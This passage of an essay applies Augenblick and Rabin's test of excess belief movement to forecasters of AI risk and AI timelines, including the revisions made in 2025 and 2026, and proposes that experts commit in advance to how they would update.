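A good Bayesian could still have produced this series, because the rule is about averages. Augenblick and Rabin describe someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance that both will be heads. The estimate begins at 25%. If the coins land heads and then tails, it rises to 50% and then falls to zero, a movement of 0.3125. If the first coin lands tails, it goes straight to zero, a movement of 0.0625. Uncertainty falls by 0.1875 in both cases. The observer makes no mistake in either, and the movement averages 0.1875 over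 all four possible pairs of tosses.

A single series can count against someone only if the movement is very large. A Bayesian who starts at 10% should expect a total movement of at most 0.09, however long the series. Because movement is never negative, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 1.8, which would take 45 swings of 20 percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about 42 series like the one above.

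They also show that nobody can reject the Bayesian explanation from one series of very small movements. This matters for the suspicion that began the debate over AI skeptics, since a person who stays near 0.1% for ten years will always pass the test. Combining the two camps would not help much, because a skeptic's rise from 0.1% to 1% adds only 0.000081 to total movement, while a concerned expert's fall from 25% to 20% adds 0.0025, about 30 times as much.

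Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 political events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a lasting habit.

People can revise their beliefs too much or too little without being motivated to. They revise too much if they overreact to news or neglect what they already knew, and too little if they underreact or favour their existing belief. Augenblick and Rabin mention a variant of the test that would be better at detecting whether people lean towards a belief they want to hold, but researchers would have to know which belief that was. They would not know this for a concerned expert who dreads catastrophe but would also like to be proved right.

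### The forecast revisions of 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive have recently moved both later and earlier. During 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led work on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his date for AGI from about 2028 to about 2030. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, then moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All of the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

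Augenblick and Rabin's test cannot show whether reversals like these are excess movement if forecasters gave only dates. They proved that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a Bayesian, because such values have no fixed scale. A move of three years is large for someone who was sure of the date to within a year but small for someone who was unsure to within thirty. Probabilities that the AI will arrive by a stated year would avoid this problem.

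Revising a timeline is also different from revising an estimate of catastrophe. Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 30% if powerful AI arrives before 2029 and 20% if it arrives later. If they raise their probability of an early arrival from 20% to 80%, their overall estimate should rise from 22% to 28%. A skeptic who thinks AI will be manageable whenever it arrives has no reason to change their estimate.

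Shorter timelines matter more for skeptics who relied on having plenty of time. In Field's survey, 42% of the AI experts agreed that AGI was too distant to worry about. Anyone in that group who now expects it within two years, but is no more worried, needs a different reason for not worrying. If they immediately find one they never mentioned before, that would be some evidence of motivated reasoning. The same applies to concerned experts who based their fears on short timelines, then lengthened those timelines in 2025 and stayed just as worried.

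No one appears to have published a comparison of either kind of revision with earlier promises. The 2023 forecasts are the obvious place to start, but the public file lists participants under aliases, so FRI would have to contact them again. Researchers would need each person's estimates from shortly before and after an event, because a change since 2023 could be due to anything that has happened since then. They would also have to allow for overlap between events. Someone who promised to double their odds after each of two events need not quadruple them after both, since the first may have made the second likely.

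Experts could make such promises without waiting for a study. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a post prompted by Carlsmith's essay, gives one person's predictions for roughly the following year and how they think they should update if the predictions prove wrong. The writer calls the forecasts speculative and imprecise, but critics can check even a rough promise if it has a date.
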